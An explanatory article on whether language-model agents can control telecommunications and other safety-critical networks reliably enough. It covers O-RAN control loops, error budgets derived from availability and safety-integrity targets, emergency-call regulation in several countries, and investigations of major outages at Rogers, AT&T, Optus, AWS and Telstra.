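# Whether natural-language control is reliable enough for telecommunications and other safety-critical networks

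## What natural-language control of a network means

In natural-language control of a network, people give instructions in ordinary language and a language model interprets them. A language model is an AI system that has learned from large amounts of text and responds to prompts with text, program code or commands. Some designs connect the model to tools that let it read measurements from the network, change settings and take several steps towards a goal. Engineers call such a model an agent. In a few designs, the controllers also write to one another in ordinary language. The established alternative combines trained staff with deterministic algorithms, which always give the same output for the same input and state.

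In a simple example from *AgentRAN* (Elkael, D'Oro and colleagues, 2025), a network's operator, the company that runs it, wants traffic from emergency sensors to take precedence over home broadband. Today the operator's staff adjust scheduling weights, power targets and resource allocations by hand, which may mean changing dozens of parameters on many pieces of equipment. With natural-language control, someone would type the request as a sentence and software would work out the settings.

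### The parts of a mobile network and what controls them

The radio access network (RAN) consists of base stations, whose antennas exchange radio signals with phones and other devices. The transport network consists of the fibre, microwave links and routers that carry traffic between the RAN and the core. The core is software in the operator's data centres. It checks who a subscriber is, tracks where each device is, sets up calls and data sessions, and connects them to the internet and to other operators.

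The fastest decisions in the radio part fall to the scheduler, a program in the base station. 5G divides time into slots of 0.0625 to 1 millisecond, and in every slot the scheduler decides which devices may use which blocks of spectrum. Elkael, Polese and colleagues (2025), in *ALLSTaR*, describe the usual sequence: the scheduler first repeats data that failed to arrive, then works out from recent error rates how densely it can encode data for each device, and then shares out the remaining blocks. A common rule for the sharing, proportional fairness, ranks devices by a ratio:

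priority = rate the device could achieve now ÷ average rate it has had recently

A phone that could receive 10 Mbit/s now and has averaged 5 Mbit/s gets a score of 10/5, or 2. Another that could receive 40 Mbit/s and has averaged 40 Mbit/s gets a score of 1, so the scheduler serves the first phone before the second even though its signal is worse. Manufacturers mostly write schedulers in fast compiled languages and use a few well-tested algorithms, because the program has to finish on time in every slot.

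Routers in the transport network run routing protocols to exchange information about which links work and compute paths from it. When a digger cuts a fibre, they reroute traffic automatically, although engineers set the link weights that influence which path they choose. The core follows procedures defined by 3GPP, the standards body for mobile systems. Rule-based automation runs on top, for example to start another copy of an overloaded program.

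Staff do the rest, which is a lot of work. Gajjar and Shah (2026) argue in *Agents Should Replace Narrow Predictive AI as the Orchestrator in 6G AI-RAN* that language models should take over much of it. They point out that people now translate business goals and service agreements into numerical thresholds by hand, and that fault-finding relies either on engineers who compare logs or on rule-based systems that fail when a fault matches no known pattern. Because a language model would mostly do this work, it should usually be compared with an engineer or a script, and only seldom with the scheduler.

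### Three time scales

The O-RAN ALLIANCE, an industry body, writes open specifications for building and controlling the RAN. It sorts control loops by speed. A control loop is the repeated cycle of measuring a system, deciding on a change and applying it. The timings below follow the *O-RAN Architecture Description* (2026), in the edition that ETSI, the European standards institute, published in March. Several of the example tasks come from *dApps* (2025), which sets out an architecture for the applications in the first row.

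| Time for one loop | Application | Where it runs | Typical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 ms | dApp (proposed) | Inside the base station | Sharing out spectrum slot by slot, steering radio beams |
| 10 ms to 1 s | xApp | Near-real-time controller | Handing phones from cell to cell, balancing load |
| Over 1 s | rApp | Non-real-time controller, part of the management system | Setting policies and guiding the faster loops |

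Every scheduler already performs control below 10 ms. The dApp would let someone other than the base station's manufacturer supply the logic for this control, but it is still at the research stage. *dApp Architecture and Interfaces* (Polese, D'Oro and colleagues, 2026), a report for O-RAN's research group, sets out a design. *Bringing dApps to OCUDU* (Feraudo, Shirkhani and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier versions on two other software stacks and adds one for OCUDU, an open-source base station from the Linux Foundation. The OCUDU version delivers data to the dApp but cannot yet carry commands back.

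Two provisions in the ETSI text matter for putting a language model into this structure. First, for any given task, the slow loop has to be much slower than the fast one. Otherwise the combination will be unstable, because a controller that moves the target before the loop beneath it has settled ends up reacting to the effects of its own changes. Second, if the near-real-time controller fails, the base station must continue to provide service, perhaps less efficiently. This protects users if the controller stops responding, but not if it keeps working and sends a bad instruction.

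Language models are too slow for the top row. Gajjar and Shah say a model often needs hundreds of milliseconds to answer, and they rule out using one for scheduling. They would place large models in the slowest band and small, compressed models in the middle band, where the small models would adjust the goals and limits of conventional programs.

### Intents

The idea of telling a network what to achieve and leaving the settings to software predates language models. Engineers call a statement of the desired outcome an intent, and the approach intent-based networking. *Intent-Based Networking* (Clemm, Ciavaglia and colleagues, 2022), written for the Internet Research Task Force, contains the reference definitions. The document is informational and is not an internet standard.

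An intent goes through a five-stage cycle, which *Advanced LLM-Enhanced Intent-Based 5G Network Management using Dynamic Semantic Routes* (2026) takes from a survey by Leivadeas and Falkner. Someone states the intent (profiling), software turns it into policies (translation) and settles clashes with other intents (resolution), the network applies the result (activation), and measurements then show whether the network still delivers what the operator asked for (assurance). Translation was long the weak stage because conventional software handles free-form sentences badly, and language models fill that gap. The other stages can still use conventional software, and 3GPP's specification for intents includes a check, before anything happens, on whether the network can fulfil the request.

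Assurance deserves more attention than it tends to get. *SoK* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 139 groups of papers on the subject, distinguishes the moment when equipment acknowledges a command from the later moment when measurements show the effect. An operator who sees only the acknowledgement knows that the base station accepted a setting, but not whether the sensors are getting their data through.

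### One request, three uses of a language model

Suppose the sensors are battery-powered cameras. During an emergency, the operator types that the cameras now have high priority and need at least 30 Mbit/s each. A language model can handle this request in three different ways.

In the simplest arrangement, the model translates the sentence into a record of settings: a minimum rate for the cameras, a higher place in the scheduler's ranking, and a cap on home broadband. The model's work ends there. A person or a program then checks the record, and the management system loads it. Li and colleagues distinguish between selecting and generating settings. A model that selects from four priority profiles prepared by engineers can pick the wrong one but can't create a new one. A model that generates the values itself can produce a record that is correctly formatted but wrong for the network. For example,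 if the cell can carry 100 Mbit/s from devices to the base station and the request adds up to 120 Mbit/s for four cameras, no setting will satisfy it. An ordinary program is better suited to this arithmetic, which Li and colleagues treat as a third kind of step, computation.

The model can also keep making decisions while the network runs. AgentRAN, which Elkael and colleagues tested on a small 5G network in a laboratory, works this way. A manager agent reads the operator's sentence and writes narrower instructions, also in words, for an agent that controls transmission power and another that controls scheduling. About once a second, the power agent reads recent measurements and sets a target for each device's signal quality. In every slot, a conventional program in the base station compares the measurement with the target and tells the device to raise or lower its power. The scheduling agent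 adjusts the caps on each group's data rate. Guardrails, which are fixed limits outside the language model, stop the power agent from moving a target by more than 3 decibels at a time. Nobody reviews individual decisions before they take effect, but the agents' written reasoning is available afterwards.

The model can also write the program that controls the network. In ALLSTaR, Elkael and colleagues had language models write schedulers in Lua, a small programming language, from descriptions in research papers. For the cameras, such a program might have one function that puts them in their own group with a reserved share of the spectrum, another that sets upper and lower limits for each device, and a third that ranks devices within the group. An ordinary server tests the code for endless loops, memory errors, and allocating more spectrum than exists. Code that passes is then tested on a real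 base station to see whether devices connect and receive some data. If the code fails at either stage, the model receives a report and tries again. Once the program is live, an ordinary scheduler runs in every slot without the language model.

These uses differ greatly in how often the model can make a mistake. A translator might handle a few requests a day. An agent that decides once a second makes 86,400 decisions a day. An agent that makes 1,000 changes a day acts about once every 86 seconds, which puts it in the slow band with the rApps. A scheduler with half-millisecond slots runs about 173 million times a day, but if a language model wrote it, the model could make mistakes only while writing the code. Any flaw in that code, however, recurs whenever the conditions that trigger it do. Elkael and colleagues found that the ranking functions were the most error-prone part, with rare cases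 in which some users get no service, and they advise operators to reuse ranking functions that have already been through long tests.

*Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys the use of language models to control power grids, vehicles, robots and other physical systems, and arrives at a similar ordering. It finds the strongest guarantees where a model works at design time and engineers verify its product before use, weaker ones where it adjusts the goals of a proven controller, and the weakest where it chooses the actions itself. The ordering seems right, but the strength of the design-time guarantee depends on how engineers verify the product. ALLSTaR's tests cover a limited number of situations, so passing them is weaker evidence than a proof of the program's properties. Real systems also use models in more than one of these ways. AgentRAN translates instructions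 and makes decisions in the loop, and its design also has a component that writes new control programs.

### Safety-critical networks

A network is safety-critical if its failure can injure or kill people, or seriously damage property or the environment. Mobile networks qualify because people use them to call ambulances. In a power grid, protective relays must disconnect a faulty line within a fraction of a second, before the fault destroys equipment or spreads. Railway signalling prevents two trains from being on the same stretch of track at once, and on many lines drivers receive permission to proceed by radio.

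These networks differ in what counts as a safe failure. A train that loses contact with the signalling system can stop, which makes passengers late. A mobile network has no equivalent safe state, because shutting it down can prevent someone from calling an ambulance.

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical processes. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on automatic protection working correctly or failing safely. The Purdue model, the usual map of OT, arranges equipment in levels from the machinery up to the office. The first two columns below follow CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight other agencies. The third column is a loose analogy, since Purdue sorts equipment by function while O-RAN sorts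 control loops by speed.

| Purdue level | In a power or water system | Nearest counterpart in a mobile network |
|---|---|---|
| 0, field devices | Sensors, valves, circuit breakers | Antennas and radios |
| 1, local controllers | Programmable controllers that regulate one process | Scheduler in the base station |
| 2, local supervision | Control systems and operators' screens for one process | Near-real-time controller and its xApps |
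| 3, site-wide supervision | Systems that oversee a whole site, stores of past measurements | Management system and its rApps |
| 4 and 5, business networks | Planning, analysis, office systems | Planning, customer and billing systems |

According to CISA, operators typically use predictive machine learning at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, potentially on data copied out of the control network. The telecommunications proposals place language models at lower levels. An agent that works as an rApp sits at the counterpart of level 3, and the small models that Gajjar and Shah have in mind would sit at level 2. A water company that used a system like AgentRAN to control its pumps would be putting a language model much closer to the machinery than is customary in its industry. If the model made safety decisions, the company would also be going against the advice of the nine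 agencies.

The AgentRAN paper, by Elkael and colleagues, leaves open "whether language-based control can meet the stringent requirements of production networks", above all for safety-critical functions. These requirements vary by network. For a mobile operator, the limit is usually a few minutes of lost service a year; for a railway signalling system, it is a rate of dangerous failures per hour. The paper acknowledges that the same network state may lead to slightly different actions on different occasions, and the system relies on measured feedback and guardrails to compensate for this variation. For functions that need highly predictable behaviour, the paper suggests replacing the language model with a simpler, nearly deterministic one trained on its decisions. It leaves requests that no setting can satisfy to later work.

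## Turning a reliability requirement into an error budget

A reliability requirement may limit lost service to a few minutes a year, or it may limit dangerous failures per hour. These limits are in different units, and neither can be compared directly with an agent's mistakes. To judge a controller, an engineer has to find the requirement that applies to whatever the controller can change, then convert it into a tolerable rate of harmful actions, which are changes that would interrupt or degrade service if nothing stopped them. The error budget is the amount of failure that the requirement permits over a period, and every possible cause of failure has to share it.

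### Availability, deadlines and dangerous failures

Availability is the fraction of time a service works. Telecommunications engineers often aim for 99.999%, or "five nines". A year has 365.25 × 24 × 60 = 525,960 minutes, so the permitted downtime is:

525,960 × 0.00001 ≈ 5.26 minutes a year

Each extra nine divides the allowed downtime by ten. Four nines allow about 53 minutes a year, and six nines about 32 seconds. The percentage means little until someone specifies what has to work and for whom. If a call depends on five pieces of equipment in a row, each with five nines and no backup, the caller can expect about 26 minutes of downtime a year.

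For machines that cannot use a late message, 3GPP defines reliability as the share of sent packets that arrive within the time the service needs. Its general target for ultra-reliable low-latency communication, in TR 38.913, is that 99.999% of 32-byte packets cross the radio network within 1 millisecond. For controlling moving parts in factory machines, 3GPP's TS 22.104 lists availability targets of 99.999% to 99.99999%. A message that arrives later than the machine can tolerate counts as downtime.

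A cell that stays on all year but delivers one packet in 1,000 late has perfect availability in the ordinary sense, but its late-packet rate is 100 times the target of one in 100,000. A language model's settings affect whether packets arrive on time, and its mistakes would differ from ordinary radio errors. Brief interference might disrupt a few packets, whereas a wrong setting can delay every packet until someone corrects it. For a machine that sends 1,000 packets a second, the target allows about 315,000 late packets a year. A setting that makes every packet late for 30 minutes produces 1.8 million, nearly six years' allowance. Those late packets also come in one unbroken run, which is worse for a robot arm than the same number scattered over six years.

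Dangerous failures per hour are the unit of IEC 61508, the general international standard for functional safety. It gives each safety function, such as stopping a machine when someone opens its guard, one of four safety integrity levels (SILs). For functions that work continuously, or that the system needs more than once a year, the levels are:

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Upper limit as an interval |
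|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | One in about 11 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | One in about 110 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | One in about 1,100 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | One in about 11,000 years |

Only dangerous failures count towards the failure rate, such as a railway signal that wrongly turns green. A signalling system could stop the trains by mistake every month and still satisfy SIL 4, although its availability would be poor. The level applies to the whole safety function, including its sensors and switches, so it makes little sense to call a language model "SIL 2" on its own. The standard also has requirements for how engineers develop the software, so meeting the failure rate is not enough.

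Aviation has a stricter and better-known limit. Under US and European regulators' guidance for large aircraft, a catastrophic failure, typically one that destroys the aircraft, should happen on average no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The regulators derived this limit from an error budget. Accident records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. The regulators then assumed, by their own account arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, and gave each an equal share. Each failure is therefore allowed a thousandth of the overall accident rate. A network operator that gives its whole availability budget to one agent leaves nothing for other causes of failure.

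### What the law requires of telecommunications operators

Five nines comes from engineering practice and contracts. In the United States, Britain, the European Union and Australia, the main legal duties on emergency calls and resilience are to take certain measures and report outages above a certain size. An operator can therefore meet its availability target and still break the law.

In the US, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) rewrote its reliability rules for 911, the emergency number, in June 2026. *Facilitating Implementation of Next Generation 911 Services (NG911)* (2026) requires companies that route or carry emergency calls to call centres to take "reasonable measures" to keep the service reliable. They can show this by certifying that they have physically separate paths with no common point of failure, continuous power with automatic switching to backup sites, and monitoring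 that detects faults automatically. The rules exclude companies that only originate calls for another company to deliver, so they do not cover every part of a mobile operator's business. Other FCC rules, however, require mobile operators to transmit 911 calls. Newly covered companies have 18 months from a future public notice to comply, and the same delay applies to the new technical benchmarks. The order also replaces yearly certificates with a single one that companies update after material changes, which might well include handing emergency routing to an agent.

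British law is broader. A condition quoted by Ofcom, the communications regulator, requires telephone providers to "take all necessary measures" to ensure uninterrupted access to emergency organisations. The Communications Act adds a duty to take appropriate and proportionate measures against outages. *Network and Service Resilience Guidance for Communications Providers* (Ofcom, 2024) describes what the regulator normally expects, though providers may choose other methods if they can explain why. Ofcom counts poor testing and management of changes among the risks that providers must assess, so an operator that lets an agent change settings without review should be prepared to justify that choice. Ofcom has enforced these duties, fining BT £17.5 million over failures in the service that answers and forwards 999 calls. *Ofcom warns UK phone providers to ensure customers can contact 999* (ISPreview,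 2025) reported that the regulator began a wider check in November 2025 on whether providers meet their obligations.

In the EU, Article 108 of the European Electronic Communications Code requires member states to ensure that providers of voice services take all necessary measures for uninterrupted access to emergency services. The NIS2 Directive, a cybersecurity law that also covers accidental failures, requires operators to manage risks to their networks and report significant incidents. Both are directives, so each country's own law sets the exact duties.

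Australia has the most specific rules on network changes. Since 1 November 2025, carriers have had to test that emergency calls get through, share information during outages, and explain after a major outage how they will prevent another, according to *Access to the emergency call service during network outages*, guidance from the communications regulator, ACMA. A code that ACMA (2025) registered also requires thorough testing of proposed changes that may affect emergency calls. Under the text in ACMA's *Proposed amendments to the Telecommunications (Emergency Call Service) Determination 2019* (2026), carriers would have to share information before making changes that will affect the delivery of such calls. An agent that makes a change every 86 seconds could not wait for people to run the tests and send the notices each time. Its operator would have to automate both, or keep the agent away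 from any setting that can affect emergency calls.

These Australian rules may change again. A 2025 Act (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025) created the office of Triple Zero Custodian, named after the emergency number 000, and let ACMA direct companies to act or provide information. The Department of Infrastructure's *Triple Zero Legislative and Regulatory Review consultation paper* (2026) reopened the whole framework for review in May 2026.

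The reporting rules are more numerical. The US entries below follow the Code of Federal Regulations, *47 C.F.R. § 4.9*, which the June order did not change. The British entries follow Ofcom's 2022 *General statement of policy under section 105Y of the Communications Act 2003*. A user-minute is one user without service for one minute.

| Place | Mobile outages to report | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|
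| US | At least 30 minutes, if the outage potentially affects 900,000 user-minutes of telephone service, a main switching centre or a 911 call centre | Call centre in 30 minutes, FCC in 120 minutes, final report in 30 days |
| UK | 1,000 customers for an hour or 100,000 for any time, on a network that gives access to emergency services | Usually 3 hours if urgent, otherwise 72 hours |
| EU | "Significant" incidents, including severe disruption of service | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report a month later |
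| Australia | Major or significant outages that affect emergency calls | Information in real time, with a further report after major outages |

The British thresholds may soon change, or may already have changed. Ofcom's *Draft revised general statement of policy under section 105Y* would count cell sites as well as customers. A mobile operator would report the loss of 150 sites for any length of time, 25 sites for two hours, or a single rural site for eight hours. Ofcom explained in *Proposals to update our General Statement of Policy under section 105Y* (2026) that outages affect people in towns and the countryside differently. The consultation closed on 4 August, and the law firm CMS wrote in *Ofcom consults on updated telecoms security incident reporting guidance* that Ofcom expected to publish its final statement in autumn 2026. Anyone who applies these thresholds should check which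 set is in force. Ofcom also notes in the draft that an operator must report an incident with a significant effect even if it falls below the thresholds.

### An agent that makes 1,000 changes a day

Suppose an operator wants to know how reliable an agent must be if it changes settings in a mobile network 1,000 times a day. The average downtime it causes for each customer is:

downtime per customer per year = N × p × D × f

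N is the number of actions a year, and p is the chance that an action is harmful, so N × p is the expected number of harmful actions. D is the length of the resulting outage in minutes and f is the share of customers who lose service. The operator knows its downtime budget and wants p, so it rearranges the formula:

p = budget ÷ (N × D × f)

Say that each harmful action cuts off 1% of customers for 30 minutes, that nothing stops it beforehand, and that the agent may use the whole five-nines budget. The agent makes 365,000 changes a year, so:

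p = 5.26 ÷ (365,000 × 30 × 0.01) ≈ 0.000048

The budget allows the agent at most about one harmful change in every 21,000, or 17 or 18 a year. An agent whose changes were harmless 99.9% of the time, which would be an excellent score on most tests of language models, would make about 21 times as many harmful changes as the budget allows.

The 30 minutes and the 1% are assumptions, and the answer depends heavily on them.

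| Change to the example | Highest tolerable p, per 100,000 actions | Harmful actions a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 | 17.5 |
| Outage lasts 3 minutes | 48 | 175 |
| Outage lasts 5 hours | 0.48 | 1.75 |
| One cell in 10,000 affected (f = 0.01%) | 480 | 1,750 |
| Every customer affected (f = 100%) | 0.048 | 0.175 |
| 10 actions a day | 480 | 17.5 |
| 86,400 actions a day, one a second | 0.056 | 17.5 |
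| Agent gets a tenth of the budget | 0.48 | 1.75 |
| Four nines required instead of five | 48 | 175 |

The share of customers affected has the widest range. The tolerable p is about 1 in 200 if a mistake is confined to one cell, but about 1 in 2 million if it takes down the whole network. Confining a language model's mistakes to one cell would therefore help more than most plausible improvements to the model. But network design is moving away from this kind of containment. The FCC notes that newer 911 networks collect traffic from wide regions, which raises the risk of widespread outages unless their design is robust. Ofcom makes a similar point about operators that run more services on shared hardware.

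D covers the time to notice a problem, find its cause and undo the change. It is short if a program monitors the right measurement and reverses the last change, and long if engineers first have to work out that the agent caused the problem.

The way an engineer counts actions to get N is partly arbitrary. If an agent splits one adjustment into ten small steps, the formula requires p to be ten times lower for each step, although the network may be at no greater risk. Harmful actions per year are easier to compare between systems and don't depend on how the agent divides its work.

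Giving the agent the whole budget is generous, because storms, power cuts, severed cables, faulty hardware and staff errors also use some of it, and may use it all in a bad year. With a tenth of the budget, still a large share for one program, the agent could make one harmful change in about 208,000. An operator could justify a larger share if the agent replaced staff or scripts that already cause outages, since their part of the budget would become available.

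The formula can also give a badly wrong answer if an operator multiplies the average D by the average f, because large outages tend to last longer. Suppose that, of 100 harmful actions, 99 cut off 0.1% of customers for 10 minutes and one cuts off 90% for 5 hours. The average outage then lasts 12.9 minutes and the average share is about 1%, which looks milder than the running example. Multiplying these averages gives 0.13 minutes of downtime per customer for each harmful action. The true figure is 2.7 minutes, about 21 times as much, and nearly all of it comes from the single large outage. The operator should calculate D × f for each outage and then take the average. A short trial will probably miss the rare large outage.

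Real outage records would help fill in the numbers, but in the US the FCC presumes that operators' reports are confidential, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cellular Network Outage Reporting and Restoration During Disasters*. Australia, by contrast, now requires telcos to publish registers in a consistent format, covering every major outage and significant local outage that ended on or after 31 March 2026, according to ACMA's *Telcos required to publish outage registers from 30 June* (2026).

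An agent that barely met the budget could still cause outages that its operator must report often. On a network with 3 million customers, each harmful action in the example cuts off 30,000 people for 30 minutes, or 900,000 user-minutes. The FCC used these same figures to illustrate its reporting threshold. If the outages affected telephone service, a US operator of that size would have to report one every three weeks while still meeting five nines. In Britain, the same outage would fall below Ofcom's 2022 thresholds because it lasts less than an hour and affects fewer than 100,000 people. On a network with 10 million customers, it would affect 100,000 people, and Ofcom would expect a report.

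The budget is also far looser than anything in IEC 61508. The agent makes about 42 changes an hour, so a p of 4.8 in 100,000 means 0.002 harmful actions an hour, which is 200 times the upper limit for SIL 1. If the same agent directly performed a safety function on a railway, and every harmful action were a dangerous failure, p would have to stay below 2.4 in 10 million for SIL 1 and 2.4 in 10 billion for SIL 4. Showing that an agent is good enough to tune a mobile network therefore provides very little evidence about whether it could control railway signals.

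### Why an average hides a failed emergency call

The 5.26 minutes are an average over all customers, and almost nobody's actual downtime is close to it. If each of the 17 or 18 outages hits a random 1% of customers, about 84% of customers have no outage all year and the other 16% lose service for at least half an hour. If the outages always hit the same 1%, perhaps because the agent repeatedly makes errors on the same group of rural cells, those customers lose almost nine hours a year. Their availability is then 99.9%, even though the average across the network is still 99.999%.

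The average also gives every minute the same weight, whether someone is watching a video or calling an ambulance. According to the FCC's *Second Report and Order* on outage notices, Americans make an estimated 240 million or more emergency calls a year, or about 0.7 per person. At that rate, a network's 10 million customers make 7 million emergency calls a year. Each outage in the running example would coincide with about 4 of these calls, for a total of about 70 a year. Some callers would get through on another network. But emergencies and outages tend to coincide, because a storm can cause both and because an agent is more likely to meet conditions it handles badly when the network is damaged or overloaded.

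How a network fails can affect whether a caller gets through on another one. If a base station goes silent, a phone can look for another operator's signal and place the emergency call there. If the base station loses its link to the core but keeps transmitting, the phone may stay connected to it and the call fails. ACMA therefore requires carriers to "wilt" a base station, or take it off the air, once it has lost all connection to the core and cannot carry emergency calls. So an agent that switches a cell off by mistake may create less danger than one that leaves it on the air with a broken route for emergency calls. The formula counts the two mistakes equally if they last equally long, and an availability monitor might not register the second as an outage if data and ordinary calls still work.

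Regulators do not average such failures across customers. Cyber Daily's *ACMA takes Optus to court over 2025 Triple Zero failures* (2026) reported that the Australian regulator sued the operator Optus in July 2026 over an outage in September 2025. The regulator alleges 1,005 separate breaches, each a failure to give a customer access to the emergency service. If 1,005 customers on a network of 10 million lost all service for a full day, average downtime per customer would rise by only 0.14 minutes, less than 3% of a five-nines budget. Ofcom proposes to make operators report any incident that reduces the ability to answer or correctly route emergency calls, however few customers it affects, and any incident they know is linked to a potential loss of life.

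An operator therefore needs a separate and much smaller budget for changes that can affect emergency calls. In the network of 10 million customers, cutting the expected number of emergency calls affected by the agent's outages from 70 a year to one would require lowering p from 4.8 in 100,000 to about 7 in 10 million. The operator could instead prevent the agent from changing those settings.

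## How reliable the present controllers and operators are

A language model would take over work that engineers and conventional programs do now, and both already cause outages. An agent that missed a five-nines budget could still be an improvement if the engineers or programs it replaced missed the budget by more. Ideally, an operator would compare the agent's rate of harmful changes with theirs. But operators seldom publish how many changes they make, though more is known about how the largest outages happened.

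### Five large outages

Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024) examines the Canadian operator Rogers, and the FCC's *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings* (2024) examines AT&T's mobile network. Kerry Schott reviewed the failure at Optus for the company's board, and *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025) summarises and criticises that review. AWS describes its own disruption in *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. In the newest case, Telstra, another Australian operator, commissioned Technology Audit Partners' *Findings Report on the July 8th Telstra Outage* (2026).

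| Outage | What began it | Duration | Affected | Failed emergency calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogers, July 2022 | Staff deleted a routing filter | 26 hours | Over 12 million customers | Censored in the published report |
| AT&T, February 2024 | Staff installed misconfigured equipment | At least 12 hours | Over 125 million devices | Over 25,000 |
| Optus, September 2025 | Staff isolated a firewall without rerouting its traffic | Almost 14 hours | Emergency callers in several states | About 75% of over 600 |
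| AWS, October 2025 | Two automated processes interfered with each other | About 14.5 hours | No figure | No figure |
| Telstra, July 2026 | A timing server restarted with a date in 2006 | About 8 hours for most, up to 3 days for some | 8.8 million phone users | Over 600 |

Rogers was in the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade when staff deleted a filter to tidy up the configuration of some routers. The filter had limited the routing information that these routers sent to the routers at the centre of the network. Without it, they sent far more than the central routers could process, and the central routers began to crash within two minutes. Rogers ran its mobile and fixed services over the same central routers, so customers lost both. Their 26 hours without service equalled nearly 300 years of the downtime that five nines allows.

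Xona Partners found that the central routers had no overload limit, a setting that caps how much routing information a router will accept. Such a limit could have prevented the crash. A laboratory test might also have caught the mistake, but Rogers' procedures did not require one for this phase. The company's risk-rating algorithm had rated the first phase as high-risk, but it rated this one as low-risk because the previous phases had gone well. After the crash, engineers needed about 14 hours to find the cause. They had made several changes that night and did not know which to reverse, and the network they used for repairs depended on the routers that had crashed.

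An AT&T employee misconfigured new equipment, and another installed it without the peer review that company procedures required. Neighbouring equipment passed the error on because it lacked a control that would have contained it. Three minutes after the installation, the network entered "protect mode", an automatic response that stops errors from spreading, and disconnected all its devices nationwide. Staff reversed the change in about two hours, but all the phones then tried to reconnect at the same time and overloaded the systems that register them, which prolonged the outage by about ten hours. An operator that estimates the length of an outage from the time it takes to undo a change can therefore underestimate it by a factor of six.

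The Optus failure affected almost only emergency calls. Nokia, the company's contractor, had upgraded 15 of 18 firewalls without trouble. Before the sixteenth upgrade, an engineer had doubts about the procedure and isolated the firewall as a precaution. Staff had not done this in previous upgrades of this type. The written procedure lacked the step that reroutes traffic first, and the three engineers who reviewed it did not notice. The network rerouted ordinary calls automatically, but not emergency calls. Nokia's engineers assumed that the two alerts that went off were false alarms triggered by the upgrade. Optus also monitored emergency calls only as a national total, which hid the regional failure. A test call to the emergency number from each affected region would have exposed it within minutes.

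Information Age's *Optus staff may face termination over fatal Triple Zero outage* reported that the outage has been linked to multiple deaths. Schott's figures imply that about 450 calls failed, but ACMA (2026) alleges 1,005 in its court case.

Telstra's outage began when staff replaced the chassis of a timing server in Melbourne to fix a power fault. GPS satellites broadcast the date partly as a week number from 0 to 1,023, so the count restarts about every 19.6 years and a receiver must determine which cycle it is in. The server's GPS card lacked a software update to handle this, so after the restart it calculated a date 1,024 weeks in the past, in November 2006.

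Network equipment is meant to guard against a bad clock by comparing several time sources and following the majority. In 2020, however, Telstra changed its timing network so that servers could take the time from one another, and even from equipment they supplied. Its timing servers in three cities were therefore no longer independent. The wrong date circulated through these loops until most sources gave it, and the rest of the network then adopted it. Information Age's *Telstra ignored warning signs before massive outage* put the number of affected phone users at 8.8 million, and SBS News' *Independent review finds Telstra failed to prioritise systems behind major network outage* (2026) also reported disruption to trains and electronic payments.

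Telstra had put this job in its highest risk category, but Technology Audit Partners found that staff did not check the equipment's software beforehand or confirm afterwards that the server was giving the right time. *Telstra outage sparks call for enforceable reliability standards* (Davis, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive said the team had followed the relevant procedure. The investigators considered the procedure itself inadequate. TelSoc, an Australian telecommunications society, reported that Telstra had also received a warning notice in 2022 and a reminder from a support supplier in January 2026.

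### When automation does the wrong thing

No engineer made a change before the AWS outage. AWS automatically updates DNS, the directory computers use to find a service's network addresses from its name. One program, the Planner, regularly writes new plans for the directory, and three copies of another, the Enactor, apply them. Before applying a plan, an Enactor checks once that the plan is newer than the one in use.

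That night, one Enactor made the check and then ran into unusually long delays. Meanwhile, a second Enactor applied a much newer plan and started to delete old ones. The first then overwrote the new plan with its old one, because its check was out of date. The second deleted the old plan, which was now the active one, and every address for DynamoDB, a database service, disappeared from the directory. The automation could not repair this. Engineers found the problem in 50 minutes and restored the directory by hand after a little over two and a half hours, but services that relied on the database took another 12 hours to recover fully.

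During the recovery, automatic health checks removed working equipment from service. New servers had joined before they received their network settings, so they alternately failed and passed the checks. The extra work slowed the checking system, which triggered automatic removals of capacity. Engineers eventually turned those removals off.

Deterministic algorithms can consistently produce wrong results. AWS's programs, AT&T's protect mode and the algorithm that rated Rogers' change as low-risk all followed their code, but their designers had not foreseen the state the network was in. Advocates of language models can fairly argue that a system that interprets unfamiliar situations might do better in such states than one that applies a fixed rule.

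One large advantage of conventional software is that engineers can usually trace a fault and remove it. AWS worked out the exact order of events, then turned off the two programs worldwide until it had fixed the flaw. Within 48 hours of its outage, AT&T had scanned its network and added the missing control to other equipment that lacked it. With a language model, engineers can record and replay the prompt that led to a bad decision, but there is no faulty line of code to correct. They can add an instruction or retrain the model to make the same mistake less likely, but it may still happen when someone words the request differently.

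This advantage is real but limited. The AWS fault depended on the relative timing of several programs, and such faults are very hard to reproduce. A repair also removes only the fault that engineers have found. More importantly, a language model would mostly replace engineers, who aren't deterministic either. Nobody can replay the review in which three Nokia reviewers missed a step, or prove that the next three won't miss one. Traceability is therefore a strong argument against replacing a proven algorithm with a language model, but a much weaker one against giving the model work that people now do by hand.

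### How often faulty changes cause outages

Investigations tend to focus on large outages, which may not be typical. The most useful statistics come from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which collects reports of significant incidents from national regulators. *Telecom Security Incidents 2024* (Naydenov, Rodrigues Carvalho and Taurins, 2025) counted 188 incidents and measured the effect of each in user hours.

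| Main cause, 2024 | Incidents | User hours lost |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | 113 (60%) | 548 million |
| Human error | 35 (19%) | 402 million |
| Natural phenomena | 25 (13%) | 605 million |
| Malicious action | 15 (8%) | 184 million |

Faulty software changes and updates appear under both of the first two categories, with 183 million user hours under system failure and 341 million under human error. (These add up to slightly more than the 515 million that the agency gives as the total for faulty changes.) Whether a bad update counts as a system failure or a human error seems to depend on who fills in the form, so an operator can learn little from the 60% about how well its staff perform.

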